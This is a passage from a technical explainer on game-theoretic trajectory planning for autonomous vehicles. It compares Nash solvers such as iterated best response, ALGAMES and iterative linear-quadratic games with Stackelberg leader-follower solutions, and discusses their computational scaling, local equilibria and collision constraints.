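3. Do the same for vehicle 2, using vehicle 1's new plan, and continue through vehicle $N$.
4. Repeat the whole sweep until no vehicle changes its plan.

If the sweeps converge, every plan is a best response to the others, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. When each vehicle chooses from a finite list of $m$ actions, one sweep evaluates $mN$ actions, which is only 50 for ten vehicles with five actions each. With continuous trajectories, one sweep solves $N$ ordinary single-vehicle planning problems, each with a few extra collision terms for every other vehicle.

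In *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, Liu and Liu (2026) simulated five vehicles crossing an intersection with a variant of this method. A vehicle changed its plan only if that lowered its cost by more than a set amount. The planner averaged about 2.5 sweeps each time it replanned. To save time, they started from the previous plan shifted forward by one step, and improved each response only a few times instead of solving for it fully. The results were close to the full solution while the vehicles were far apart. They were least accurate in the middle of the intersection, where the game changed most from one moment to the next.

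Liu and Liu chose costs that make the scene a potential game, in which vehicles that take turns choosing their best responses can't cycle through the same choices forever. In other games they can, as in the earlier race between a car trying to overtake and one trying to block it. If the rear car picks the left, the front car moves left. The rear car then prefers the right, the front car moves right, and the rear car prefers the left again. The sweeps never stop because the race has no pure equilibrium, since in each of the four combinations of left and right, one of the cars would do better by switching.

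Cycling can also happen when an equilibrium exists. In the gap-sharing game, each car's best claim is half of the space the others leave, so with three cars the equilibrium is a claim of 1/4 each. If all three start with claims of 0 and always respond at the same moment, each first claims 1/2. Any two cars then fill the whole gap, so each car's best response is 0, and the claims alternate between 0 and 1/2 forever.

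If the three cars take turns responding instead, their claims are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 after the first sweep, about 0.31, 0.28 and 0.20 after the second, and eventually 1/4 each. Simultaneous responses would also have converged with only two cars, so adding the third car is what prevents convergence. This could matter on the road because cars that run separate planners and react to each other's latest movements may not take turns.

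Even when iterated best response converges, it can be slow. Bhatt, Jia and Mehr (2023), in *Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains*, point out that each best response generally requires solving a non-convex problem, which may have many local minima. Le Cleac'h and colleagues found that their solver, ALGAMES, reached the same accuracy 4 to 10 times faster. They concede that a sweep of iterated best response takes less computation than an ALGAMES iteration, since the computation per sweep grows only in proportion to the number of players, but iterated best response needs so many sweeps that it is slower overall.

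### Solving all the vehicles' conditions together

Many solvers for continuous trajectories write down the conditions that each vehicle's plan must meet, then solve all of them as one system. Let $z_i$ contain vehicle $i$'s states and controls over the whole horizon, and $z_{-i}$ those of the other vehicles. Vehicle $i$ minimises $J_i(z_i, z_{-i})$ under two kinds of constraint. The equations $F_i(z_i) = 0$ make its motion follow from its controls, and the inequalities $h(z_i, z_{-i}) \le 0$ keep the vehicles apart. The Lagrangian combines the cost with the constraints, using multipliers $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ as weights:

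$$L_i = J_i(z_i, z_{-i}) + \lambda_i^\top F_i(z_i) + \mu_i^\top h(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

Vehicle $i$'s KKT conditions are then

$$\nabla_{z_i} L_i = 0, \qquad F_i = 0, \qquad h \le 0, \qquad \mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \mu_i^\top h = 0.$$

The first condition means that no small change to vehicle $i$'s own plan lowers its cost, to first order, without breaking a constraint. The last condition means that a collision constraint can have a nonzero multiplier only when the two vehicles are at the minimum allowed distance.

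The gradient is taken with respect to $z_i$ only. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (Fieni, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) notes that the other car's variables count as constants in this calculation. Their values are unknown until the solver finishes, but vehicle $i$'s conditions contain no term for how those values would change if $z_i$ changed.

The two-car gap game shows what this saves. Car 1's gain is $x_1(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. If $x_2$ is constant, the gain is highest when

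$$1 - 2x_1 - x_2 = 0.$$

If car 1 were the leader, $x_2$ would be car 2's response $r_2(x_1)$, and the condition would become

$$1 - 2x_1 - r_2(x_1) - x_1 r_2'(x_1) = 0.$$

The extra term contains the slope of car 2's response function, so the leader has to know how car 2 would respond to its claim and to nearby claims. A Nash solver needs neither the function nor its slope. It adds car 2's condition, $1 - x_1 - 2x_2 = 0$, as a second equation, and solving the two gives $x_1 = x_2 = 1/3$. A third car would add one equation of the same kind and one term to each existing equation.

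In a driving game the equations are nonlinear, so solvers use Newton's method. Let $y$ contain all the plans and multipliers, and let $R(y) = 0$ be the stacked conditions of all $N$ vehicles, with the currently active collision constraints written as equations. Starting from a guess, each iteration solves the linear system

$$\nabla R(y)\,\Delta y = -R(y)$$

and moves from $y$ to $y + \Delta y$, or part of the way there. The matrix $\nabla R$ consists of $N \times N$ blocks. As Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, explain, the diagonal blocks capture each vehicle's influence on its own conditions, and the others capture how vehicle $i$'s conditions shift when vehicle $j$'s plan changes. Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras add that competing interests make the matrix less symmetric, which can make the iterations oscillate or converge slowly.

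Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, give exact problem sizes for a merge and an intersection. Each vehicle has four states and two controls at each of 20 steps, which makes 120 variables. It also has 80 dynamics equations, each with its own multiplier, so each vehicle adds 200 unknowns before counting any collision constraints.

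| Vehicles | State and control variables | Dynamics equations | Possible collision constraints | Dense linear solve, relative to two vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 1 |
| 4 | 480 | 320 | 480 | 8 |
| 6 | 720 | 480 | 1,200 | 27 |
| 8 | 960 | 640 | 2,240 | 64 |

The last column uses the usual estimate that solving a dense system of $k$ linear equations takes about $k^3$ operations, and it omits the multipliers for collisions. The number of collision constraints grows with the number of vehicle pairs, roughly as $N^2$, but only the active ones enter the linear system. Zhang and Tsiotras still expect these constraints to limit this kind of solver to a moderate number of strongly interacting vehicles.

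Solving the system usually takes less computation than solving a dense one, because most entries of the matrix are zero. For example, a vehicle's state at one step depends directly only on the step before. Le Cleac'h and colleagues use this sparsity to make the computation per iteration grow linearly with the number of steps, though it still grows with the cube of the number of players.

Going from two vehicles to ten multiplies the work of the dense solve by 125 and the number of joint actions by 390,625. But an exhaustive search of the joint actions finds every pure equilibrium among them, while Newton's method finds at most one solution near its starting guess.

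### Two solvers from 2019

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, replaced the driving game with a series of simpler ones. If motion is linear and every cost is quadratic, a computer can find a feedback Nash equilibrium directly by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Their algorithm takes the starting state, the players' dynamics and costs, and an initial strategy for each player. Each iteration then does the following:

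1. Simulate everyone's motion under the current strategies.
2. Approximate the dynamics as linear and each cost as quadratic around that motion.
3. Solve the approximate game.
4. Move the current strategies a small step towards its solution.

The algorithm often diverged when it took a full step, because its approximations hold only near the simulated motion. A solver for ordinary optimisation can try several step sizes and keep one that lowers the cost, but in a game one player's cost may have to rise as another's falls, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues mostly used a small fixed step. The algorithm outputs a feedback strategy for each player.

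They give a bound of $N^3 n^3$ on the computation needed per time step to solve the approximate game, where $n$ is the number of joint state variables. Each added car also increases $n$, so in driving games the bound grows faster than $N^3$. A follow-up, *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), reports that the computation grows only linearly with the horizon.

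On a 2017 laptop, solving a game with two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection took under 0.25 seconds from a cold start. In a test with a small robot and two people crossing a room, each new plan started from the previous one and took under 50 milliseconds to compute.

ALGAMES uses the stacked KKT conditions instead, and treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint, whereas the other method adds a penalty to the cost. It takes the costs, the constraints and a starting guess, which by default is the paths the vehicles would follow with no control. Each round runs Newton's method, raises the multipliers on any constraints that the result violates, and multiplies the penalty for violations by ten. The output is an open-loop plan for every vehicle.

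In the 2021 version of their paper, Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared the two methods over 100 runs of each scene with a 5-second horizon. The table gives the mean times.

| Scene | Players | ALGAMES | Iterative linear-quadratic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 ms | 104 ms |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 ms | 197 ms |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 ms | 705 ms |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 ms | 752 ms |
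| Intersection | 3 | 116 ms | 362 ms |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 ms | 1,905 ms |

Going from three players to four made ALGAMES take 9.7 times as long in the merge and 4.4 times as long at the intersection. Under the cubic rule, the factor would be only about 2.4, but that rule applies to a single iteration, and a more crowded scene probably needs more iterations. At the intersection, the other method was slower with two players than with three because Le Cleac'h and colleagues had to raise its collision penalty tenfold to get acceptable solutions.

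Replanning is much faster than planning from scratch. In the three-car merge, ALGAMES updated its plan every 14 milliseconds on average, but the standard deviation was 72 milliseconds, so some updates must have taken far longer.

Solving for all the vehicles at once helped a car merge into crowded traffic. With a conventional planner, which assumed the other cars would hold their speed, the merging car waited for all three of them to pass in 85% of 100 simulations. With ALGAMES, it merged in front of at least one of them in 96%.

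### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

Newer solvers handle more vehicles at similar speeds. The Newton method of Zhang and Tsiotras was significantly faster than both older solvers in simulations with two to eight cars. On a track with four miniature race cars, it typically produced a new 20-step plan in under 130 milliseconds. In *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026), Zhang and Tsiotras describe another solver, more than four times faster than earlier ones of its kind, which they used to race six miniature cars with an average solution time of 120 milliseconds. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025), however, describes PATH, the standard general-purpose solver for stacked conditions, as too slow for frequent replanning, and ALGAMES as scaling poorly with the number of players.

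*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) reports solution times of 0.4, 1.9, 5.2 and 10.4 seconds for one, two, three and four vehicles. Going from two to four vehicles multiplied the time by 5.5, less than the factor of 8 that cubic growth would give. These times are too long for steering a car, but the model is meant for simulating traffic, and its code is unoptimised.

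The study also tested its solutions by letting one driver at a time look for a better plan. When the solver had converged, 93–94% of drivers could not cut their cost by more than 1%. When each driver had planned independently, only 58–60% passed the same test.

Even a game with only two vehicles can take a lot of computation to solve. Fieni and colleagues solved a two-player game between Formula 1 cars over an entire lap, including each car's battery use and the effect of the other car's wake. Their largest problem had about 70,000 variables and 257,000 constraints, and solutions took 3 to 18 minutes on a laptop.

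### Local solutions and starting guesses

A vehicle's plan can satisfy the KKT conditions and still be worse than similar plans, because the conditions also hold at saddle points, where a small change has no first-order effect on the cost but a change in the right direction would still lower it. Zhang and Tsiotras's Newton solver therefore checks the curvature of each vehicle's problem after finding a solution. When the solver didn't correct its steps, many solutions failed this check, especially with more cars. When it did, and could restart from up to ten random guesses, it found a solution that passed in every merge with two to seven cars and in 98% of those with eight.

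A solution that passes is only a local equilibrium. No vehicle can gain by adjusting its plan slightly, but one might gain a lot by going ahead of another car instead of behind it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that the result of their iterative linear-quadratic method may not even be a local equilibrium of the original game, because the approximation drops some of the ways in which one player's controls affect another's costs.

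A bad starting guess can also make a solver fail. ALGAMES failed in 5 of 1,000 three-car merges with slightly varied starting positions. Its default guess ignores collisions, so the guessed path of a fast car may run through a slower one ahead. Le Cleac'h and colleagues think the road boundaries then keep the solver from separating the two paths.

Starting from the previous plan saves time, but in the race-car work with the faster solver, Zhang and Tsiotras found that the solver might then keep searching for a gap between two rivals instead of a way around them. So they ran two solvers in parallel from fresh guesses, one that applied no control and one from a simple steering program that ignored the other cars.

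### Several equilibria, or none

Different starting guesses can also lead the planner to different valid solutions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had three simulated people swap places in a narrow hallway and started their algorithm from 500 random strategies. Nearly all the results fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom. ALGAMES found two solutions to a merge from 20 random guesses, with a different car going first in each.

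The number of possibilities can grow very quickly as vehicles are added. If $N$ vehicles have to pass through the same spot one at a time, there are $N!$ possible orders, which means 6 for three vehicles and 720 for six. Not every order is necessarily an equilibrium, but finding the best equilibrium requires considering many of them. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) reports computation times for a planner that lists the different ways the players could pass one another, discards unpromising ones, and then solves the game. Its games are potential games, which are easier to solve than most. The times are means over 100 simulations with the faster of two solver settings.

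| Players | Listing the ways to pass | Discarding unpromising ones | Solving the game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 ms | 0.35 ms | 6 ms | 22 ms |
| 4 | 20 ms | 1.5 ms | 23 ms | 44 ms |
| 5 | 30 ms | 21 ms | 117 ms | 168 ms |
| 6 | 337 ms | 624 ms | 183 ms | 1,144 ms |

With six players, the planner took five times as long to select which solutions to look for as to solve the game. A solver that accepts the first equilibrium it reaches avoids this extra time.

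Shared collision constraints can produce a continuous range of equilibria. Suppose two cars are 8 metres apart but must be at least 10 metres apart, and each would rather not move. If car 2 moves half a metre away, car 1's best response is to move 1.5 metres. If car 2 moves the full 2 metres, car 1's best response is to stay put. Every way of splitting the 2 metres between them is therefore an equilibrium.

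In the KKT conditions, this appears as one active constraint with two multipliers, one for each car, which leaves more unknowns than equations. In one example, Le Cleac'h and colleagues counted 17 active constraints and 17 independent directions in which they could shift the solution. Shifting it along the main ones favoured one vehicle at the expense of others. ALGAMES removes the ambiguity by giving both cars the same multiplier. In the two-car example, if both cars have the same quadratic cost of moving, each then moves 1 metre. This is a sensible convention, but real drivers may not follow it.

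Since each car plans for itself, two cars may settle on different equilibria. Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated a merge in which both cars ran ALGAMES but deliberately started from very different guesses. In about a third of 100 runs, the cars initially found different equilibria. In one case, each planned to let the other go first. Replanning usually resolved the mismatch quickly, for instance because one of the solutions was no longer physically possible, and only 2 of the 100 pairs still had different solutions at the end. When the mismatch persisted, each car tended to keep its own solution. Both cars knew each other's cost functions and used the same solver, so it could well be harder to reach agreement with a human driver.

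A finite game may instead have no pure equilibrium, as when one car tries to overtake and another tries to block it. An exhaustive search then finds none, and iterated best response runs until it reaches its limit on the number of sweeps. A mixed equilibrium still exists but is harder to compute. A planner that stops at its sweep limit returns a joint action whether or not that action is an equilibrium. The $N(m-1)$ comparisons take little computation and can check this before the car acts.

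## Computing a leader-follower solution, and what each added level costs

Leader-follower solutions lack the quick check available for simultaneous solutions, because the planner must recompute every follower's response for each leader move it tries. The extra computation is small with two vehicles but rises steeply as levels are added to the order of play.

### Two cars with a short list of actions

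Suppose a leader and a follower each choose one of $m$ accelerations. The planner can find the Stackelberg solution in three steps:

1. Take one leader action and compute the follower's cost for each of its $m$ possible responses.
2. Keep the response with the lowest cost, and compute the leader's cost for that pair of actions.
3. Do the same for the other leader actions, then choose the one with the lowest cost to the leader.

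With five accelerations, this takes 25 evaluations of the follower's cost and 5 of the leader's. Kataria and colleagues use this procedure in their Stackelberg controller. Their Nash controller checks the same $m^2$ combinations, but it computes the shared function of their potential game for each one and keeps the combination with the lowest value. The two controllers therefore require almost the same amount of computation.

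Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, measured a similarly small difference in computing time with continuous controls. Their Nash method averaged 22.6 milliseconds per time step and their Stackelberg method 24.1 milliseconds. Three cars were crossing the intersection, but the planner split the scene into two-car games, so these times don't show how computing time would grow in a leader-follower game with more cars. Hang and colleagues define their Nash solution for any number of players but their Stackelberg solution for only two.

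Backward induction solves the last mover's problem first. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) applies it to overtaking. The method finds the other car's best response to every possible sideways control by the overtaking car, then builds that response function into the overtaking car's problem. The predictions depend heavily on the other car's assumed cost function, whose weights the designers adjusted by trial and error until the predicted responses matched the most common ones in recorded human driving.

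### Working backwards through a chain

In a chain, backward induction starts with the last car. With three cars and five possible accelerations each, cars 1 and 2 have 25 combinations of moves. The planner finds car 3's best response to each combination, which takes 125 cost evaluations. For each of car 1's five moves, it then compares car 2's five options, looking up car 3's response to each, which adds 25 evaluations. Finally, it compares car 1's five options, looking up both followers' responses, which adds 5 more for a total of 155.

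In general, the response function of the $k$-th car is a table with $m^{k-1}$ entries, one for each combination of earlier moves. The total number of cost evaluations is

$$m + m^2 + \dots + m^N = \frac{m(m^N - 1)}{m - 1}.$$

| Vehicles | Entries in the last vehicle's response function ($m = 5$) | Cost evaluations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 4 | 125 | 780 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 19,530 |
| 8 | 78,125 | 488,280 |
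| 10 | 1,953,125 | 12,207,030 |

If each of $N$ drivers picks from a list of $m$ moves and sees the earlier drivers' choices, the chain has $m^N$ outcomes, the same number as the simultaneous game, so listing them all is equally hard in both. Backward induction always finds a solution to the chain without randomisation, because each car has a best response in a finite list once the designer has chosen a rule for ties. The simultaneous game may have no such solution, as in the race between an overtaking car and a blocking one.

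The simultaneous game is easier to solve because, if iterated best response converges, the planner can find and check a solution for ten cars without evaluating most of the 9.8 million outcomes. In a leader-follower chain, the planner generally has to compute how the followers would respond even to moves that the cars ahead of them don't make.

### How a move that nobody makes can matter

In the following example, car 1 is on a ramp and can merge or wait. Car 2 is in the lane car 1 would merge into, and can stay there or move left. Car 3 is coming up fast in the left lane, and can slow down or hold its speed. The cars commit to their choices in numerical order.

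| Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Cost to car 1 | Cost to car 2 | Cost to car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | Moves left | Slows | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Merges | Moves left | Holds speed | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Merges | Stays | Slows | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Merges | Stays | Holds speed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Waits | Moves left | Slows | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Waits | Moves left | Holds speed | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Waits | Stays | Slows | 3 | 0 | 1 |
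| Waits | Stays | Holds speed | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If car 2 moves left, car 3 slows down because doing so gives it a cost of 2 instead of 5. When car 1 merges, car 2 therefore moves left at a cost of 2 rather than staying and braking at a cost of 4. Car 1 therefore merges, at a cost of 1.

Now suppose car 3's driver is less patient, so slowing down for car 2 would cost 6 instead of 2. Car 3 would then hold its speed if car 2 moved left, causing a near miss, so car 2 would stay in its lane and brake if car 1 merged. For car 1, the cost of merging is now 4 and the cost of waiting is 3, so car 1 waits, car 2 stays in its lane and car 3 holds its speed. Car 1's choice changes because of how car 3 would respond to a lane change that car 2 never makes.

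The outcome in which car 1 waits, car 2 stays and car 3 holds its speed is also a Nash equilibrium, whichever driver is in car 3. The planner can confirm this with three comparisons: merging would raise car 1's cost from 3 to 4, moving left would raise car 2's from 0 to 9, and slowing would raise car 3's from 0 to 1. None of these comparisons uses car 3's cost of slowing for car 2, so that cost doesn't affect whether the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. It does determine whether the outcome is the solution of the chain.

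The difference grows with the number of cars. To check a proposed solution for a ten-car chain with five actions per car, the planner has to show that none of car 1's four alternative actions would be better for it. Each alternative leaves a nine-car chain with nearly 2 million possible outcomes. The planner can skip solving that chain only if it can show that car 1 would do no better with that action, whatever the followers did.

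### Putting the follower's conditions inside the leader's problem

A planner can't list every response when the cars choose whole trajectories. With one follower, it can use the follower's KKT conditions instead. Let $z_L$ and $z_F$ be the two cars' plans, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ the follower's multipliers. The leader's problem becomes

$$\min_{z_L,\, z_F,\, \lambda,\, \mu} J_L(z_L, z_F)$$

subject to the leader's own constraints and the follower's KKT conditions, which are the same as in the simultaneous game.

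The solver now chooses both the leader's and the follower's plans, but the follower's plan must satisfy the follower's conditions. This turns a bilevel problem into an ordinary one with more variables and more awkward constraints.

In *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*, Burger, Fischer and colleagues use this method for an automated car that leads a human driver, planning 6 seconds ahead in 30 steps. Because the follower's plan is a variable in the leader's problem, they could limit how much the leader inconveniences the follower. In one simulated lane change without a limit, the leader kept its speed and the follower had to brake hard. When they capped the braking the leader could cause at 2 metres per second squared, the leader sped up during the manoeuvre instead.

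The follower's KKT conditions guarantee a best response only if its problem is convex, which driving problems rarely are. Otherwise, the solver may give the follower a plan at a saddle point, or one that maximises its cost. Burger and colleagues say a planner can make the follower's problem convex by approximating its constraints as linear and its cost as quadratic, but the solution is then a best response only in the approximate problem.

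Fieni and colleagues instead add the follower's cost to the leader's, so the solver searches for a plan that is also good for the follower. This makes the solver less likely to pick a maximum, but it also changes the leader's objective. In the gap-sharing game, for example, a leader that maximised the two cars' combined gain would claim none of the gap instead of half.

They also found that a solver might return a local solution in which the leader does worse than under Nash, although the leader should always be able to match its Nash cost. They therefore solve the Nash game first and require the leader's cost to be no higher than in that solution. With both changes, the leader in the gap-sharing game would claim a third, the same as its Nash share. Their Formula 1 game is far more complicated, and its Nash and Stackelberg solutions did differ, but the gap-sharing example suggests that the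 added term can hide some of the leader's advantage.

### Why collision constraints cause trouble

One of the follower's KKT conditions, $\mu^\top h = 0$, requires that for each collision constraint, either the multiplier is zero or the cars are exactly at the minimum distance. On a graph of distance against multiplier, the allowed points form an L.

Standard optimisation methods assume that the gradients of the constraints describe the nearby allowed points well. The precise versions of this assumption are called constraint qualifications. Burger and colleagues note that the usual ones fail at every allowed point of the leader's problem, not only at the corner. A solver may then be unable to find reliable multipliers for the leader, or to detect a good solution when it reaches one.

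The simultaneous game has the same two-state conditions, but a Nash solver only has to find a point that satisfies them and the other equations. A Stackelberg solver has to search the points that satisfy them for the one that is best for the leader. Burger and colleagues cover each car with two circles, which gives four pairs to keep apart at each step and 120 collision constraints over the horizon. If each constraint can be active or inactive, there are more than $10^{36}$ possible patterns. Most are physically impossible, but passing ahead of another car and passing behind it produce different patterns, and a solver that starts in one may never reach the other.

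Both groups soften the corner by replacing $\mu^\top h = 0$ with

$$\mu^\top h \ge -\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number; Fieni and colleagues apply this to each constraint separately. The L then becomes a thin region that a standard solver can handle. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the problem easier but the follower less realistic, since it may brake as if it had reached the minimum distance when it is still further away.

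### What a third level adds

A leader with one follower needs the slope of that follower's response. If a second follower is added to form a chain, the leader also needs to know how the slope of a follower's response changes.

To see why, suppose three cars each choose a single number, with no constraints. Write $\partial_k J_i$ for the rate at which car $i$'s cost changes with car $k$'s choice. Car 3 moves last and sets

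$$\partial_3 J_3 = 0,$$

which determines its response function $r_3(u_1, u_2)$. Car 2 takes that response into account, so its condition is

$$\partial_2 J_2 + \partial_3 J_2 \, \partial_2 r_3 = 0.$$

The second term is the effect that car 2 has on its own cost by influencing car 3. Car 1's condition is

$$\partial_1 J_1 + \partial_2 J_1 \, r_2' + \partial_3 J_1 \left(\partial_1 r_3 + \partial_2 r_3 \, r_2'\right) = 0.$$

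This contains $r_2'$, the slope of car 2's response to car 1. The planner finds that slope by differentiating car 2's condition, which already contains $\partial_2 r_3$, the slope of car 3's response to car 2. The result therefore includes the second derivatives $\partial_{12} r_3$ and $\partial_{22} r_3$.

Suppose car 2 can make car 3 brake by moving towards car 3's lane. Car 2 decides how far to move based on how strongly car 3 would react to each extra centimetre. To predict how its own merge would change car 2's decision, car 1 needs to know whether car 3's reaction gets stronger or weaker as the cars move.

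Khan and colleagues derive the same result for whole trajectories. They start with a follower that leads nobody and write down its KKT conditions. They then make a linear approximation of these conditions to find how its plan and multipliers would change with the plans of the cars ahead. This gives the slope of the response:

$$\text{slope} = -\left(\nabla_{w}\, \pi\right)^{-1} \nabla_{z_L}\, \pi,$$

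where $\pi$ contains the follower's conditions, $w$ its plan and multipliers, and $z_L$ the plans of its leaders. The formula works only if the matrix $\nabla_w \pi$ is invertible. They add the response to the problem of the next car up as a constraint, write down that car's conditions, and continue to the top of the chain. With three levels, the top leader's conditions contain the second derivative of the last follower's response, and the order keeps rising with depth.

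In a chain of $N$ cars, the first car's conditions contain derivatives of the last car's response up to order $N-1$. Newton's method differentiates these conditions once more to find its next step, so Li, Sojoudi and colleagues find that building the Newton system for the $i$-th player takes derivatives of the last player's response up to order $N-i+1$. For the first of four cars, that means derivatives up to the fourth order. A Nash solver for open-loop plans still needs no derivatives of other players' responses.

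Higher-order derivatives of the followers' responses also require smoother cost functions. The first derivative of a follower's response depends on second derivatives of its cost, the second derivative depends on third derivatives of the cost, and so on. A collision penalty that is smooth enough for a Nash solver may therefore have too few derivatives to compute the leader's strategy in a long chain.

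### How large the derivatives become

In the merging simulation of Khan and colleagues, each vehicle has four state variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed) and two controls (acceleration and turning rate). Over 10 steps, this makes 60 variables per vehicle. The first derivative of one follower's response to one leader therefore has $60 \times 60 = 3{,}600$ entries. Each higher derivative has 60 times as many entries as the one before it.

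| Order of derivative | One follower, one leader | Distinct entries, using symmetry | Last of four cars in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 | 3,600 | 10,800 |
| Second | 216,000 | 109,800 | 1,944,000 |
| Third | 12,960,000 | 2,269,200 | 349,920,000 |

Symmetry helps because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The last column, which does not use symmetry, is larger because the last of four cars responds to three plans with 180 variables in total. Storing the third derivative of that response at ordinary precision would take about 2.8 gigabytes.

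These figures overstate the computation. Many entries are zero. A vehicle's states also follow from its controls, so a solver could in principle work with only the 20 controls, and one follower's third derivative would then have 160,000 entries. A solver can also avoid storing the full arrays, because it only needs their products with other quantities. But it would still have to differentiate through the followers' problems one more time for each level, and repeat this whenever the plans changed.

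In the simultaneous game, a fourth car adds another row and column of blocks to the Newton matrix. In a leader-follower chain, it also adds an order of differentiation, and each order multiplies the size of the full derivative arrays by the number of variables in the plans chosen earlier in the chain.

### Feedback games are nested in time as well

The cars in a feedback Stackelberg game instead commit to one step at a time, in the same order at every step. Li and colleagues give each player a policy whose inputs are the current joint state $x_t$ and the controls already chosen in that step. For three cars, the policies are

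$$u_{1,t} = \pi_{1,t}(x_t), \qquad u_{2,t} = \pi_{2,t}(x_t, u_{1,t}), \qquad u_{3,t} = \pi_{3,t}(x_t, u_{1,t}, u_{2,t}).$$

Each car chooses its control to minimise its cost in the current step plus its cost over the remaining steps:

$$\pi_{i,t} = \arg\min_{u_{i,t}} \left[\ell_{i,t}(x_t, u_t) + V_{i,t+1}(x_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is car $i$'s cost in the current step, and $V_{i,t+1}(x_{t+1})$ is its total cost from the next state onwards if every car follows its policy. Cars that move later in the step respond according to their policies.

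Backward induction starts with the last car to move in the last time step. It then works back through the order of play to the first car, and repeats this for each earlier time step. The follower's policy at one step is part of the leader's problem at that step, and both policies are part of every car's problem at all earlier steps. The number of nested problems is therefore the number of cars times the number of time steps. Li and colleagues test their method on two cars that make decisions at 21 successive times, which gives 42 nested problems.

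A computer can solve these problems exactly when there are few possible states and actions. But on the road, states vary continuously, and dividing them into a grid quickly becomes impractical. Each car in the test has four state variables, so with only ten grid values per variable, two cars would have 100 million joint states and three would have a trillion. The computer would have to solve a small chain game in each one at every time step.

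Li and colleagues avoid the grid by computing the policies only near one trajectory. They leave out the policies' higher derivatives, which they still consider intractable over a long horizon. In simulations of a highway merge, their algorithm converged on a solution from all ten slightly different starting states. The method can handle any number of players, but these simulations had only two.

Feedback Nash games are also nested in time, because a player's best move now depends on how the others will act later. But the players choose simultaneously within each step, so a solver can combine their conditions at that step. Some of the difficulty of a feedback Stackelberg game comes from feedback and would remain if the cars chose simultaneously. The order of play adds another set of nested problems at every step.

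### When the leader has no best choice

A feedback Stackelberg game may have no equilibrium if a follower's response jumps. Suppose a leader can approach a merge at any speed from 5 to 15 metres per second and wants to go as slowly as it can while still entering first. The follower yields if the leader is faster than 10 metres per second and passes first if the leader is slower. At exactly 10 the follower is indifferent, and it passes. The leader then has no best speed, because for any speed above 10 there is a slower one that still makes the follower yield.

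The leader then has no best speed. It can enter first at any speed above 10 metres per second, but at exactly 10 the follower passes. Whatever speed above 10 the leader picks, a slightly lower one would be better, as 10.01 is better than 10.1.

Li and colleagues explain that an equilibrium may not exist even if every player's cost is convex. The last player's response may jump, which makes the previous player's cost jump too, and a function with a jump may approach its lowest value without reaching it. Li and colleagues also state that an equilibrium exists if every player's policy and cost are continuous and the possible choices form a closed and bounded set. But continuity of the policies is hard to verify in advance, because each car's policy depends on the policies of all the cars that move after it.

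In this example, the strong convention solves the problem by making the follower yield at exactly 10 metres per second. With three levels, the choice of convention is less clear. If car 3 is indifferent, it could break the tie in favour of car 2 or car 1, and a rule that gives car 2 a best choice can still leave car 1 without one.

A computer works with limited precision, so it will return a speed just above 10. On the road, this could be worse than returning no answer, because at that speed the follower is nearly indifferent between yielding and passing, and may pass. More generally, a leader that can influence whether the follower yields or passes often does best at the edge of the range where the follower yields, so its plan has little margin for error.

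### Why quadratic costs avoid the growth

There is one important type of game in which the order of the derivatives doesn't grow. If every cost is quadratic and every constraint is a linear equation, each response is linear. Suppose the part of car 3's cost that depends on its own choice is

$$J_3 = \tfrac{1}{2} a u_3^2 + u_3 (b u_1 + c u_2 + d), \qquad a > 0.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u_3$ to zero gives

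$$r_3(u_1, u_2) = -\frac{b u_1 + c u_2 + d}{a}.$$

The slopes are $-b/a$ and $-c/a$ whatever the other cars do, so all higher derivatives are zero. Substituting this response into car 2's quadratic cost gives another quadratic. Car 2's response is therefore also linear, provided that the new quadratic still has a minimum, and the same argument applies to every car up to the first. The gap-sharing game works this way, so its long chains have simple solutions.

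For trajectories, a matrix and a constant vector describe each response, and the planner can compute the responses one after another by solving linear equations. Li and colleagues note that a computer can also solve feedback games exactly and efficiently by working backwards in time, if the games have linear motion, quadratic costs and no other constraints. Adding cars makes the matrices larger, but the amount of computation grows polynomially.

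Realistic driving games lack these properties. In Khan and colleagues' simulations, vehicles move according to the sine and cosine of their heading, and the collision cost is nearly zero at a safe distance but rises sharply closer in. Khan and colleagues point out that ignoring the higher derivatives works well when those derivatives are small compared with the first. This is more likely if the motion is nearly linear and the costs weight control effort heavily. A gentle merge on a straight highway may therefore be close to the quadratic case, but a tight squeeze between two cars is not.

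Inequality constraints also cause difficulties, even if they are linear. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a player whose cost is $(u - x)^2$ and whose control $u$ can't be negative. Its best response is $u = x$ when $x$ is positive and $u = 0$ otherwise. Both pieces are linear, but there is a kink at $x = 0$ where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. Their algorithm replaces the kink with a smooth curve,

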